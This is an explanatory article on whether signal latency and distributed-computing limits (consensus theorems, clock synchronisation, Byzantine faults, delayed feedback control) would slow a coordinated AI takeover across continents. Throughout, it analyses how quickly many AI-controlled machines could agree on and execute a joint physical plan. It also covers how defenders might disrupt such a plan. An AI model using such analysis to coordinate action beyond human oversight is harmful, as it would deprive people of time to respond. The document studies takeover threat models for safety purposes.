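# Communication delay as a limit on how fast distributed AI could act in the physical world

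## What acting together requires and how long signals take

Communication delay, or latency, is the time a message takes to get from sender to receiver. The speed of light sets a lower limit on it that no engineering can remove. This limit matters to AI safety because some AI takeover scenarios, called fast takeovers, have many machines on several continents acting together and gaining decisive physical control before people can organise a response. In the most extreme published version, everyone on Earth dies within the same second. If machines that far apart need some minimum time to coordinate, and people can notice and act within that time, these scenarios are less plausible than they look. Delay offers no protection if that minimum is very short or if the machines don't need to exchange messages while they act.

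How much a communication delay matters depends on its length and on the kind of coordination an action needs. It also depends on how fast people act, the AI systems compute, and motors and vehicles do the physical work.

### Four demands that go by one name

"Coordination" covers at least four different demands on a network, and delay affects them very unequally.

The easiest way to act together is to carry out a pre-set plan at the same moment. Each participant follows instructions fixed in advance, at a given time or on a given signal, with no further discussion. Office workers in Lisbon, Nairobi and Osaka can all stand up at noon Greenwich time without exchanging a word that day. Every message is sent beforehand, and on the day each participant needs only a good clock. If a signal replaces the agreed time, nearby machines receive it before distant ones, but the sender can correct for this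 by naming a moment slightly in the future. An order sent at noon to start at five seconds past noon arrives everywhere with seconds to spare, and all the machines that receive it start together.

Agreeing on a new plan is harder. Suppose four friends learn that the restaurant they are heading to has closed, and they try to choose another by text message. One proposes a place, two answer, the fourth has no signal, and someone objects to the price. A round is an exchange in which every participant sends its messages and then receives the others' messages. Each round takes at least as long as its slowest message, so the time to reach agreement is roughly the delay multiplied by the number of rounds. The number of rounds depends on which failures the group has to survive.

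Other joint tasks require continuous mutual correction. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase feel it tilt and adjust their grip several times a second. Engineers call this a feedback loop, a repeated cycle of measuring, computing a correction and applying it. Delay enters every cycle, so preparing in advance cannot remove it, and a late correction can do harm because it responds to a tilt that has already changed. Conversation is a mild case. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that writes telephone standards. ITU's *One-way transmission time* (2003) advises network planners to keep one-way delay below 400 milliseconds (ms) and warns that many voice calls suffer at much lower delays.

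The fourth demand is moving large amounts of data, for which delay hardly matters and bandwidth, the number of bits a link carries per second, matters a great deal. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, reported in mid-2025 that its US customers downloaded at a median of nearly 200 megabits per second at busy hours, while its cheaper plan allowed uploads at 20 megabits per second. At those speeds, one terabyte, about the size of an AI model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, takes about 11 hours to download and more than four and a half days to upload. A one-kilobyte command takes 0.4 ms to send even at the upload speed, and the rest of its delay is travel time. Professional links carry far more data per second. At 100 gigabits per second, well within what Starlink reports for the laser links between its satellites, the terabyte takes 80 seconds.

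A real operation would probably mix these demands. For instance, machines might start with a pre-set plan, then have to agree on a new one when something unexpected makes the first unworkable.

### The distance budget

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in air and about 200,000 km per second in glass, according to *A potential revolution*, a TechRadar article on new optical fibre. Two points on the Earth's surface are at most 20,000 km apart, half the circumference. Between points that far apart, a signal along the surface takes at least 67 ms at the vacuum speed of light and 100 ms in ordinary fibre, and a round trip over fibre takes at least 200 ms. Two points picked at random are on average 10,000 km apart, which halves these times.

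Hollow-core fibre, which guides light through an air-filled channel, could reduce the delay. Microsoft says it carries signals up to 47 percent faster than conventional fibre, cutting delay by about a third. That would bring the 100 ms delay through glass down to about 68 ms, almost the vacuum value. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported in June that some regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, already use the new fibre.

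Real routes are slower than the budget, some of them by a lot. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between Azure's data-centre regions, measured every minute through June 2025. The median was about 85 ms between the eastern United States and the Netherlands, 247 ms between southern England and eastern Australia, 340 ms between Brazil and central India, and 393 ms between New Zealand and South Africa. London and Sydney are some 17,000 km apart, so a straight fibre would give 170 ms, and the measured time is less than one and a half times that. Sydney and Johannesburg are only about 11,000 km apart, which would allow 110 ms, yet the median between the two Azure regions there was 382 ms. The packets very probably went through Europe, since eastern Australia to southern France took 230 ms and southern France to South Africa took 153 ms, which add up to 383 ms. On a route like that, the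 placing of the cables adds more delay than the speed of light does over the direct distance. These figures come from a well-run private network, and because they are medians, half of the measurements were slower.

A geostationary satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation at a height of 35,786 km, so a signal takes about 240 ms to go up and come back down, and a request and its reply take about 480 ms. Techlicious reported that the two main American services of this type, HughesNet and Viasat, both had delays above 670 ms in early 2026. Starlink's satellites fly at around 550 km, so a signal reaches them in only a few milliseconds. Starlink reported a median round trip of 25.7 ms for the United States at busy hours in June 2025. Independent measurements were higher. Techlicious put the national median at around 50 ms, and Speedify (2026), whose software combines several internet connections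 into one, found 54 ms among 5,806 Starlink users in the autumn of 2026. The measurements probably end at different points in the network, which would explain some of the gap.

Those three figures cover only access to the internet and leave out any long-distance travel beyond it. A message to another continent takes additional time, though lasers between satellites can carry it at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. *A Multifaceted Look at Starlink Performance*, a set of researchers' slides, describes a dish on Réunion in the Indian Ocean whose traffic reached Frankfurt about 60 ms faster through such links than over fibre.

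### Variation, clocks and broken links

A sender can easily compensate for a constant delay by sending earlier. Delay uncertainty, the unpredictable variation in delay from message to message, is harder to handle. Network engineers usually call it jitter. It is often small; among Speedify's Starlink users, for example, the median delay was 54 ms and 90% of measurements were under 65 ms. However, *A Multifaceted Look at Starlink Performance* reports outliers above 100 ms, compared with a normal range of 35 to 50 ms for the satellite hop worldwide.

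Synchronised clocks are clocks in different places that show the same time to within a known error. Uncertainty about the signal delay, rather than the delay itself, limits how closely they can agree. Suppose a machine requests the time from a distant server and the reply arrives 250 ms later. The machine sets its clock to the time in the reply plus 125 ms, which is half the round trip. If each leg took 125 ms, the clock is exactly right, and the same would be true of a longer trip with equal legs. If the request took 100 ms and the reply took 150 ms, the clock is 25 ms slow, and the exchange alone does not reveal the error.

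Machines can synchronize their clocks without using the network if each has a satellite-navigation receiver, which keeps time to within a millionth of a second almost anywhere with a view of the sky. A machine that loses the signal relies on its own quartz oscillator, which ordinarily drifts by up to about two seconds a day.

Links also fail outright. A partition is a break in the network that leaves groups of machines unable to reach one another. Storms, power failures and damaged undersea cables all cause partitions, and Starlink, which has a commercial interest in the point, notes that such events can cut off millions of people for days. It gives a fair example in the power cut that hit all of Spain and Portugal, when nearly every other form of broadband there eventually went down while its satellite service kept running. Satellite links also drop out. Speedify counted 3.2 percent downtime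 among its Starlink users, about 46 minutes a day, though it has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells protection against dropped connections. A machine cannot distinguish a partition from a slow reply. If it has received nothing for a second, it cannot determine whether the other side has crashed, the cable is cut, or the answer will arrive in the next ten milliseconds.

### The other clocks

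A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light flashes, so the 200 ms delay on the slowest internet routes is comparable to human reaction time. It is far shorter than an organised human response, which takes minutes at best and often days, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and persuade others.

Today's most capable AI systems are slow compared with networks. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many of them reason at length before they answer. In early November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed speeds for a 500-token answer, a few paragraphs of text, in its *LLM Leaderboard*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting wrote 50 tokens a second and took 12.5 seconds in total, enough time for about sixty signal round trips to the far side of the world. Anthropic's Claude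 Opus 5.5 on its maximum setting took 633 seconds, about 628 of them before the answer began. By 23 November Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking, and Artificial Analysis recorded that it averaged 41.5 minutes of computation per benchmark task on its maximum setting.

AI models also take time to process their input. From fits to its measurements, the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, took 1.3 seconds to produce its first token after an input of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds after 850,000. Agents that exchange long messages would face this delay repeatedly. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the scatter in its measurements came from queueing and routing on the providers' side, so delays may be unpredictable inside data centres as well as between them.

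Some models are much faster. The quickest in the early November ranking, Celeris-1, wrote 1,581 tokens a second and finished its 500 tokens in 0.9 seconds. Specialised chips from the company Cerebras now allow similar speeds for much larger models. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported 981 tokens a second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol, as much as 14 times the standard speed. During a fibre round trip across the world, a model writes ten tokens at 50 tokens a second and more than three hundred at 1,581. The same trip would be a long wait for the very fast minds that some writers imagine.

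The table puts the different clocks side by side. Signal times are for a message and its reply.

| Process | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellite access, United States, median | 26 to 54 ms | Starlink; Speedify |
| Eastern United States and the Netherlands, median | 85 ms | Microsoft |
| Far side of the Earth at light speed in vacuum | 133 ms | arithmetic |
| Far side of the Earth in ordinary fibre | 200 ms | arithmetic |
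| A person pressing a button at a flash of light | about 250 ms | common estimate |
| New Zealand and South Africa, median | 393 ms | Microsoft |
| Geostationary satellite service | over 670 ms | Techlicious |
| 500-token answer, Celeris-1 | 0.9 s | Artificial Analysis |
| A car braking hard from 100 km/h | 3.5 s | arithmetic |
| 500-token answer, GPT-6 Astra (low) | 12.5 s | Artificial Analysis |
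| 500-token answer, Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 10.5 min | Artificial Analysis |
| A factory finishing a batch of goods | hours or more | rough estimate |
| An airliner flying 20,000 km | 22 h | arithmetic |

Most large physical actions are slow. An electric motor can change speed in a fraction of a second, but a vehicle needs seconds to stop and a factory needs hours to produce anything in quantity. Machines still need some corrections within milliseconds. The small controllers inside a drone, for example, adjust its motors hundreds of times a second without a language model or any outside message. A machine's local autonomy, its ability to decide and correct its own actions without waiting for distant messages, largely determines how much delay it can tolerate. A car at 100 km/h covers five and a half metres, more than the width of a traffic lane, during one 200 ms round trip. This matters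 if the car's steering depends on someone on the far side of the world, but not if the car steers itself and receives only a destination from abroad.

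## Theorems on agreement: what distant machines can and cannot settle

A car that steers itself can cross a city without waiting for distant messages, but a fleet of cars has to agree on one destination, and banks on separate continents have to agree on one record of who has paid. Computer scientists have studied such tasks since the 1970s and have proved several impossibility theorems about them. Most of these theorems concern guarantees that must hold in every possible case, however unlucky, so a group of machines spread over the globe can avoid these limits by accepting a small risk of failure. A few other results show how much time agreement must take, which can be expressed in seconds once the delay is known.

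### Two generals and a messenger

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time they win, but if only one attacks it loses. The generals start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time. The problem is to work out how long the generals need to arrange the attack.

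The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and General B receives it an hour later. A won't attack yet, because A doesn't know that the message arrived, and B would stay put if it hadn't. B therefore sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Once it arrives, A knows that B has the message, but B doesn't know that A received the acknowledgement, and A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A again doesn't know whether the latest message arrived.

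No exchange of messages is enough, however clever, as a short proof by induction shows. Zero messages are not enough, because B would never hear of an attack. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but that some scheme works with k+1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, because no message follows it. In a correct scheme both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. The scheme would therefore work without that message, and k messages would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

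Halpern and Moses prove that no scheme can guarantee even the weaker goal that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. The generals can still have a high probability of attacking together. Suppose each messenger has a one-in-ten chance of capture, and General A sends six at once with the same order, then attacks at dawn whatever happens. He will attack alone about one time in a million. The extra messengers add no delay, because all six travel at the same time.

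That calculation assumes that each messenger's chance of getting through is independent of what happens to the other five. Halpern points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that real networks often lose messages through congestion, whose probability is extremely hard to estimate. Congestion or a cut cable could stop all six copies of an order at once. Machines that can send copies over cables, satellites and radio can still make that risk small, and the impossibility theorem constrains only planners who insist on certainty.

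### Common knowledge, clocks and uncertain delays

Halpern and Moses attribute the generals' problem to a lack of common knowledge. A fact φ is common knowledge in a group, written *C*φ, if everyone knows it (*E*φ), everyone knows that everyone knows it (*E*²φ), and so on without end, so that *E*ᵏφ holds for every k. Here, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the machine has observed so far.

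The difference between these levels has practical effects, as an old puzzle about children with muddy foreheads shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. If their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, both answer no every time. But if he first announces that at least one forehead is muddy, which each can already see, both answer no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Before the announcement she could not reason this way, because she didn't know that Bob knew there was any mud.

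Two levels of knowledge are enough for Alice and Bob, but simultaneous action requires every level, which is called common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct scheme, the attack is common knowledge between them. If A attacks, A can infer from the correctness of the scheme that B is attacking, and that B can infer the same about A, and so on without end. A second theorem shows that when any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge if no message had arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Since the generals do not attack if no message arrives, the two theorems together imply that they never attack.

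Both premises of this argument matter for machines. The first is that the generals start with no plan. If they had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn on Tuesday, they would have needed no messenger. Halpern and Moses note that when everyone has access to one global clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even if no messages arrive. A pre-set plan tied to the clock relies on this. They also note that machines can share common knowledge because someone gave them all the same information before they joined the system. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions would start with a great deal of common knowledge.

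The other premise is uncertainty about delivery, since slowness alone does not stop the generals. Halpern and Moses show this with two machines, R2 and D2. Every message from R2 to D2 arrives, either at once or after a fixed delay of, say, 100 ms, and both machines know this. R2 sends a message with no timestamp and must wait 100 ms to be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell whether the message was instantaneous, so it must wait 100 ms after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. The message may have taken the full 100 ms, so R2 cannot be sure that D2 has reached this point until 200 ms after sending. Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another 100 ms. Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, so the machines never reach it. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the same argument with Alice and Bob, and it holds even if the uncertainty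 is a single nanosecond.

Removing the uncertainty about delivery time solves the problem. If every message took exactly 100 ms, the fact that R2 had sent a message would be common knowledge 100 ms later. A shared clock also works if R2 writes in the message that it was sent at noon. Both machines know that messages arrive within 100 ms, so at 100 ms past noon each knows that the message has arrived, knows that the other knows, and so on through all the levels. If the maximum delay were an hour, they would have common knowledge after an hour. For reaching common knowledge, a slow link with a perfectly steady delay is better than a fast link with an erratic one.

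R2 and D2 succeed because they have both the clock and a guaranteed maximum message delay. The clock alone would not help the two generals, because their messenger may never arrive.

Halpern and Moses show that in a system with any imprecision in timing, however slight, no new fact can become common knowledge, not even among people who hear the same announcement in the same room. This applies to every real system, because none has perfect clocks. Yet people and computers coordinate all the time, and Fagin and colleagues offer two explanations. We can describe time more coarsely, so that events a millisecond apart count as simultaneous, or we can accept less than perfect coordination.

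Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge that real machines can attain. In one, everyone learns the fact within a short interval of each other. In another, everyone knows it when their own clock shows a stated time. If messages take at most 400 ms and two machines' clocks differ by at most 1 ms, the sender can name a starting time 401 ms after sending, and the two machines will start within about 1 ms of each other. A gap that small makes no difference for moving vehicles or opening valves. But Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long, machines cannot use them to coordinate actions within any fixed interval.

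### Consensus when one machine may crash

Often the machines must also choose what to do. Consensus is the task of getting separate machines to settle on one value even though some may fail. Databases need it whenever several computers must all record a payment or all discard it. The best-known consensus theorem is in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982). People often cite it loosely, so its premises are worth stating in full.

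Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. Machines that decide must all decide on the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes, which excludes the trivial rule of always choosing 0. The theorem requires only that some machine eventually decides, not that every working machine does. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but messages may take any finite time to arrive and may arrive out of order. The machines are deterministic, so the same state and the same message always lead to the same next step. They have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one. At most one machine may crash, without warning. Under these conditions, every protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has at least one possible run in which no machine ever decides.

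The proof follows the state of the whole system, which includes every machine's state and all messages in transit. Fischer and colleagues call a state bivalent if both outcomes are still possible, and univalent if only one is.

They first show that some starting state is bivalent. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. The possible starting states can be arranged in a chain in which neighbours differ in the value of a single machine. Somewhere in the chain, a state that leads to 0 is next to a state that leads to 1, and they differ only in the value of one machine, p. If p crashes before it sends anything, the other machines never receive p's value, so they reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

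Next they show that the network can always keep the system undecided. From any bivalent state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system bivalent. If it could not, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering the message forces a 0 in the first and a 1 in the second. If the step between them happens at a different machine from the one that receives the message, the two events can happen in either order with the same result, so a system already bound for 0 could end up bound for 1, which is impossible. If both events happen at the same machine, the outcome depends only on what that machine did. But the other machines must be able to decide without it, since it may have crashed, and their decision would have to match both outcomes, which is also impossible.

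The rest of the proof repeats this step. The machines take turns receiving their oldest pending message, each time after just enough other steps to keep the system bivalent. Every message eventually arrives and no machine crashes, yet the machines never decide. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because it prevents the machines from waiting for each other.

Fischer and colleagues also show that a protocol can always reach a decision if a majority of the machines are alive at the start and none dies while it runs. The difficulty comes from machines that crash partway through. They conclude that every protocol of the kind they study has a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow or unreachable machine can make all the others wait indefinitely.

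### Why the theorem sets no speed limit

The theorem does not show that a worldwide group of machines must be slow, because it contains no quantity measured in seconds. Its model allows a message to take a millisecond or a century, as long as it arrives. The theorem proves that an endless run exists but does not establish how long an ordinary run takes. The endless run happens only if the network mistimes its deliveries at every stage, forever. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, a plain-language walk through the proof, adds that designers can make the chance of such a run arbitrarily small and that real systems sometimes do have time limits.

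The two standard ways round it each drop one of the premises. The first is randomisation. Deadlocked machines toss coins, so no schedule of deliveries can prevent agreement for every result of the tosses. Halpern cites 1983 algorithms by Michael Ben-Or and Michael Rabin that reach agreement this way with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

The other way is to assume a slightly more reliable network. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, studies networks that fall between having a known maximum delay and having no maximum at all. In one version, a maximum delay exists but is unknown. In the other, the maximum is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward, called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

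Dwork and colleagues separate two requirements that the earlier theorem had joined. Their protocols never let two working machines decide differently, however badly the network behaves, but they guarantee a decision only once the network has stabilized. A machine that has found an acceptable value proposes it to the others, and decides when it has enough confirmations to ensure that no other value can become acceptable later. The time from stabilization to decision has an upper bound that depends on the number of machines and the maximum delay, so the network needs to behave well only long enough for the machines to finish. The paper won the Dijkstra Prize in 2007, and the citation published by DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, credits it with giving engineers the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

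If a network malfunctions for twenty seconds, machines using such a protocol may stay undecided for that time, but they finish soon after it recovers. People who want to slow the machines down can therefore postpone a decision by jamming or overloading the links. This works only while the disturbance lasts, and it doesn't stop plans that the machines have already settled.

### What agreement costs in rounds

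Some results do set a minimum time for agreement. Suppose the machines exchange messages in synchronized rounds and must agree even if up to f of them crash. Halpern describes a simple protocol for an army deciding whether to attack or retreat. In the first round, every soldier tells every other which he prefers. In each later round, everyone passes on everything he heard in the round before. After f+1 rounds, anyone who has heard of at least one preference for attack decides to attack, and everyone else retreats.

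The number f+1 comes from counting crashes. The survivors could disagree if one of them hears of a preference for attack in the last round and another does not. This can happen only if the news travelled through a chain of soldiers, each of whom crashed during a round after telling the next soldier but before telling everyone. Such a chain loses one soldier per round. After f rounds no more soldiers can crash, so whoever passes on the news in round f+1 tells all the survivors.

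Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong proved in 1982 that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f+1 rounds, where f is the maximum number of faulty soldiers. Halpern explains that soldiers who must act at the same moment need all f+1 rounds even when nobody crashes. If f = 1 and all the soldiers want to attack, each of them knows this after one round. But the first soldier cannot rule out that the second crashed before speaking to the third, which would leave the third in doubt. They need a second round to make their shared preference common knowledge. Early crashes, however, can speed up agreement. Dwork and Moses found that if all f faulty soldiers fall silent in the first round, the others can see who is missing and agree after one more round.

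For machines on different continents, 150 ms is a reasonable figure for one message, between half of Microsoft's measured round-trip time from England to Australia and half of that from Brazil to India. To survive ten crashes, the machines need eleven rounds, or 1.65 seconds. Each round has to be long enough for the slowest message, so a cautious designer would allow more time. At half a second per round, the same protocol takes 5.5 seconds. Most of today's language models take longer than 1.65 seconds to write a few paragraphs. Ordinary software can run the rounds, but they would take longer if a language model had to think before each message.

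The number of rounds needed grows with the number of crashes the group must survive and does not depend on the group's size. A thousand machines that must survive ten crashes need eleven rounds, the same as twelve machines. If the thousand must survive 333 crashes, they need 334 rounds, which take 50 seconds.

Agreement is much faster when things go well. Lamport (2000), in *Lower Bounds on Consensus*, measures time in message delays. An algorithm needs k message delays if some run contains a chain of k messages, each of which the sender could not send before receiving the previous one. In the good case two delays are enough, which take 0.3 seconds at 150 ms a message. One machine sends a proposal to all the others, and each of them tells everyone that it has accepted. A machine that hears enough of these announcements can decide. After the first delay every machine may have heard the proposal,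 but no machine can be sure that enough of the others have. If a machine decided then, a few crashes could leave it the only one with that decision. Lamport (2004), in *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus*, shows that general algorithms achieve the best possible number of delays in the normal case, when working machines respond and messages arrive within some bounded time.

*Revisiting Lower Bounds for Two-Step Consensus* (Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra, 2025) restates Lamport's result that a group of machines needs at least max{2e+f+1, 2f+1} members to survive f crashes and still decide in two message delays when e machines have crashed. With f = 10, a group of 21 can still decide that fast after five crashes, but a group that must do so after all ten needs 31 members. The paper re-examines the bound because newer protocols such as Egalitarian Paxos decide in two message delays with fewer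 machines.

Twenty-one machines could decide on behalf of a million and then send out the result, which takes one more signal delay. With good luck, the million machines could have a new joint plan 0.45 seconds after it was proposed, not counting time spent thinking about it. In this case, signal delay adds very little to the time a takeover would need.

### How closely clocks can agree

Lockstep rounds and simultaneous starts both rely on synchronised clocks, but uncertainty in message delay limits how closely clocks can be synchronised. Lundelius (1984), in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, considers n machines whose clocks run at a perfect rate but start at arbitrary values. The machines never fail, and every message takes between a known minimum and a known maximum time. If the delay uncertainty u is the difference between that maximum and minimum, no method of exchanging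 messages can guarantee that the clocks will agree more closely than u(1 − 1/n).

The proof is easy to follow with two machines. Suppose that messages take between 100 and 150 ms, so that u is 50 ms. In one world, messages from A to B take 100 ms and messages from B to A take 150 ms. In another, the delays are reversed and B's clock is 50 ms further behind. Every message leaves and arrives at the same clock readings in both worlds, so the machines cannot tell them apart and make the same corrections in both. Since the true difference between the clocks is 50 ms greater in one world than in the other, the corrected clocks must differ by at least 25 ms, or u(1 − 1/2), in one of them. For n machines, Lundelius builds a chain of n such worlds, shifting one machine at a time, and adds up the errors, which gives a limit of 49.5 ms for a hundred machines.

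Lundelius also gives a simple algorithm that reaches the limit, so no one can prove a stricter limit. The formula for the limit does not include the length of the delay.

Machines can do much better than this limit if they accept high probability instead of certainty. In *Probabilistic clock synchronization*, Cristian (1989) has a machine ask for the time repeatedly and keep only the quick replies. If a round trip takes barely longer than the shortest possible one, the delays in the two directions can differ only slightly. Apart from clock drift, the error is at most half the round trip minus the minimum one-way delay. Cristian measured 5,000 round trips between two IBM computers. The shortest took 4.22 ms, the median 4.48 ms and the longest 93.17 ms. By this formula, a reading with the median round trip is wrong by at most 0.13 ms, while one with the longest could be wrong by more than 44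 ms.

Machines with satellite navigation avoid the limit because they take the time from outside the network, as Cristian's time service did with radio signals from an official time station. Google's Spanner database depends on clocks set in this way. The theorem still applies to machines that have lost the satellite signal and can only compare clocks with each other, but their errors are a fraction of a second. Errors of that size would disrupt a database, or a control system that must act within milliseconds, but would hardly matter to machines trying to start something before people can react.

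### Machines that lie

The faulty machines considered so far only stop working. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages or by sending different messages to different machines. It may be a machine with corrupted memory or one that an opponent has taken over. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement among N machines, B of them Byzantine, is possible only if N is at least 3B+1, which means that fewer than a third of the machines can be Byzantine.

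Suppose one of three machines is faulty and may send false messages. Machine A orders B to attack and C to retreat, and B reports to C that A's order was to attack. C would receive the same messages if A had ordered both to retreat and B had misreported the order, so C cannot tell which machine is faulty. A report from a fourth machine would break the tie.

Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, solve this when the maximum delay is known, since B could show C the order that A signed. Machines can then tolerate any number of liars. Dwork and colleagues prove that signatures bring no such benefit when the network is only partially reliable. Suppose that f of the N machines are Byzantine. An honest machine cannot wait for more than N − f replies, because the liars may stay silent forever. But the silent machines may be honest and slow, and then all f liars are among those that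 replied. Two honest machines that each act on N − f replies might hear from different sets of machines, which have at least N − 2f members in common. At least one of these common members must be honest to prevent opposite decisions, so N − 2f must be greater than f, which means N ≥ 3f+1. If the f faulty machines crash but never lie, the two sets need only one member in common, and 2f+1 machines are enough.

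The table gives the smallest group that can survive ten faulty machines, according to Dwork and colleagues. The last column applies to deterministic protocols.

| Type of fault | Known maximum delay | Network that eventually settles | No bound on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number may fail | 21 | impossible |
| Lying, with signatures | any number may fail | 31 | impossible |
| Lying, without signatures | 31 | 31 | impossible |

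The 3B+1 condition adds no time by itself, but a defender can use it to calculate how much sabotage is enough. A group of 1,000 machines that uses such a protocol over an unreliable network can tolerate 333 machines that send false messages, but loses its guarantee at 334. To confuse a hostile group from within, the defender would have to control at least a third of the machines that take part in its decisions. That would be hard if all 1,000 take part, and much easier if 31 decide for the rest, because eleven would be enough.

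### Cut off from the others

All these protocols need messages to arrive eventually, but during a partition they may not arrive for days. The CAP theorem describes the choice that this forces on a machine. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define the three properties it is named after. Consistency means that every change appears to take effect immediately on all machines. Availability means that a machine always answers a request that reaches it. Partition tolerance means that the system still meets its guarantees when the network loses messages. Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that a system can have at most two of the three, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch later proved a formal version. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that researchers knew of this trade-off in the 1970s and rediscovered it when web companies began to spread their data over several continents.

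The proof is short. Suppose that computers in Nairobi and Osaka each keep a copy of a list showing which truck may use the last fuel depot on a route. A cable breaks, and the Nairobi computer then assigns the depot to truck 7. Someone asks the Osaka computer whether the depot is free. It has received nothing since the break, so it is in the same state as if Nairobi had made no assignment. It can answer from its old list and be wrong, or it can wait until someone repairs the cable. No program can avoid this choice, because the information it would need has not reached Osaka.

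Consensus protocols usually handle a partition by making any group without a majority wait. If a partition splits 21 machines into groups of 15 and 6, the 15 can go on deciding while the 6 wait. If it splits them into groups of 8, 7 and 6, no group can decide anything new until the network is repaired, which may take far longer than any delay that the speed of light imposes. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, who proved the theorem, reviews general techniques for living with the trade-off.

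Old information is good enough for many tasks. A thousand machines, each with orders to guard a bridge, can keep doing so through a partition. Old information is not enough when the right action depends on what distant machines have done since. If two offices sell the same airline seat during a partition, the airline can rebook one of the passengers after the repair. But if two trucks drive to a depot with fuel for only one, the second may not have enough fuel to go elsewhere.

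## Theorems on control with delayed and limited feedback

Two trucks heading for the same depot have to agree only once, but keeping either truck in its lane takes several corrections a second for as long as it moves, and delay affects each one. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback loops, sets limits for such tasks. Unlike the consensus theorem of Fischer and colleagues, these limits are stated in seconds, because they compare the delay with how fast errors grow or shrink.

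### One loop with a late correction

Suppose a remote operator keeps a boat on a straight course by correcting its sideways error, x. The simplest rule is to move the boat back towards the line at a speed of k times the error. Engineers call k the gain. Without delay the error shrinks smoothly, and a higher gain shrinks it faster. With delay, the boat responds at time t to the error it had at time t − τ:

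dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here τ is the total delay from the measurement, through the operator's computation, to the arrival of the command. The error decays to zero only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57.

Late corrections make the boat overshoot. If it is 10 m to the right of the line when the first commands arrive, and kτ = 1, it reaches the line one delay later. The commands arriving then are based on its position when it was 10 m off, so it keeps moving. It stops 5 m to the left after a second delay, and its later swings get smaller. With kτ = 2, the boat is 10 m to the left after one delay. It reaches 15 m before turning back, and each swing is larger than the last.

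At one gain between these cases, the boat swings forever by the same amount. In a steady swing of angular frequency ω, the velocity has ω times the amplitude of the displacement and leads it by a quarter of a cycle. The equation sets the velocity to −k times the displacement one delay ago. Both can hold only if ω equals k and the delay τ is a quarter of a cycle, which gives kτ = π/2.

The highest gain that avoids overshoot is about 0.37/τ, where τ is the loop delay. At this gain, the loop removes 95 percent of an error in about 4.4τ, which is 0.9 s for a delay of 200 ms and 9 ms for a delay of 2 ms.

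### Many machines averaging their values

A group of machines can run many such loops at once. For example, drones that need a common heading can each keep turning towards the headings of the drones they hear from. Control engineers call this consensus too, but the values draw closer together without any moment of decision.

Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed the effect of delay on this method in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). Each machine i has a value xᵢ and moves it towards the values of its neighbours, the machines it has links to:

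dxᵢ/dt = g · Σⱼ [xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ)]

The sum runs over the neighbours j, and g is the gain. Cepeda-Gomez (2018) explains in *Finding the Exact Delay Bound for Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems* that the equations separate into independent loops, even though every machine influences others. Any disagreement in the group is a sum of patterns, and each pattern fades on its own, as the boat's error does, with a gain of g times a number λ. These numbers are the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table showing which machines are linked. Delay does not affect the average of all the values.

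The largest eigenvalue, λmax, belongs to the pattern in which machines differ most sharply from their neighbours, such as alternating high and low values around a ring. Each machine gets a strong push from every neighbour, so this pattern is the first to overshoot. The smallest eigenvalue above zero, λ2, belongs to the most gradual pattern, such as a ring with one high half and one low half. Almost every machine has nearly the same value as its neighbours and barely moves, so this pattern fades last and determines how long the group takes to agree.

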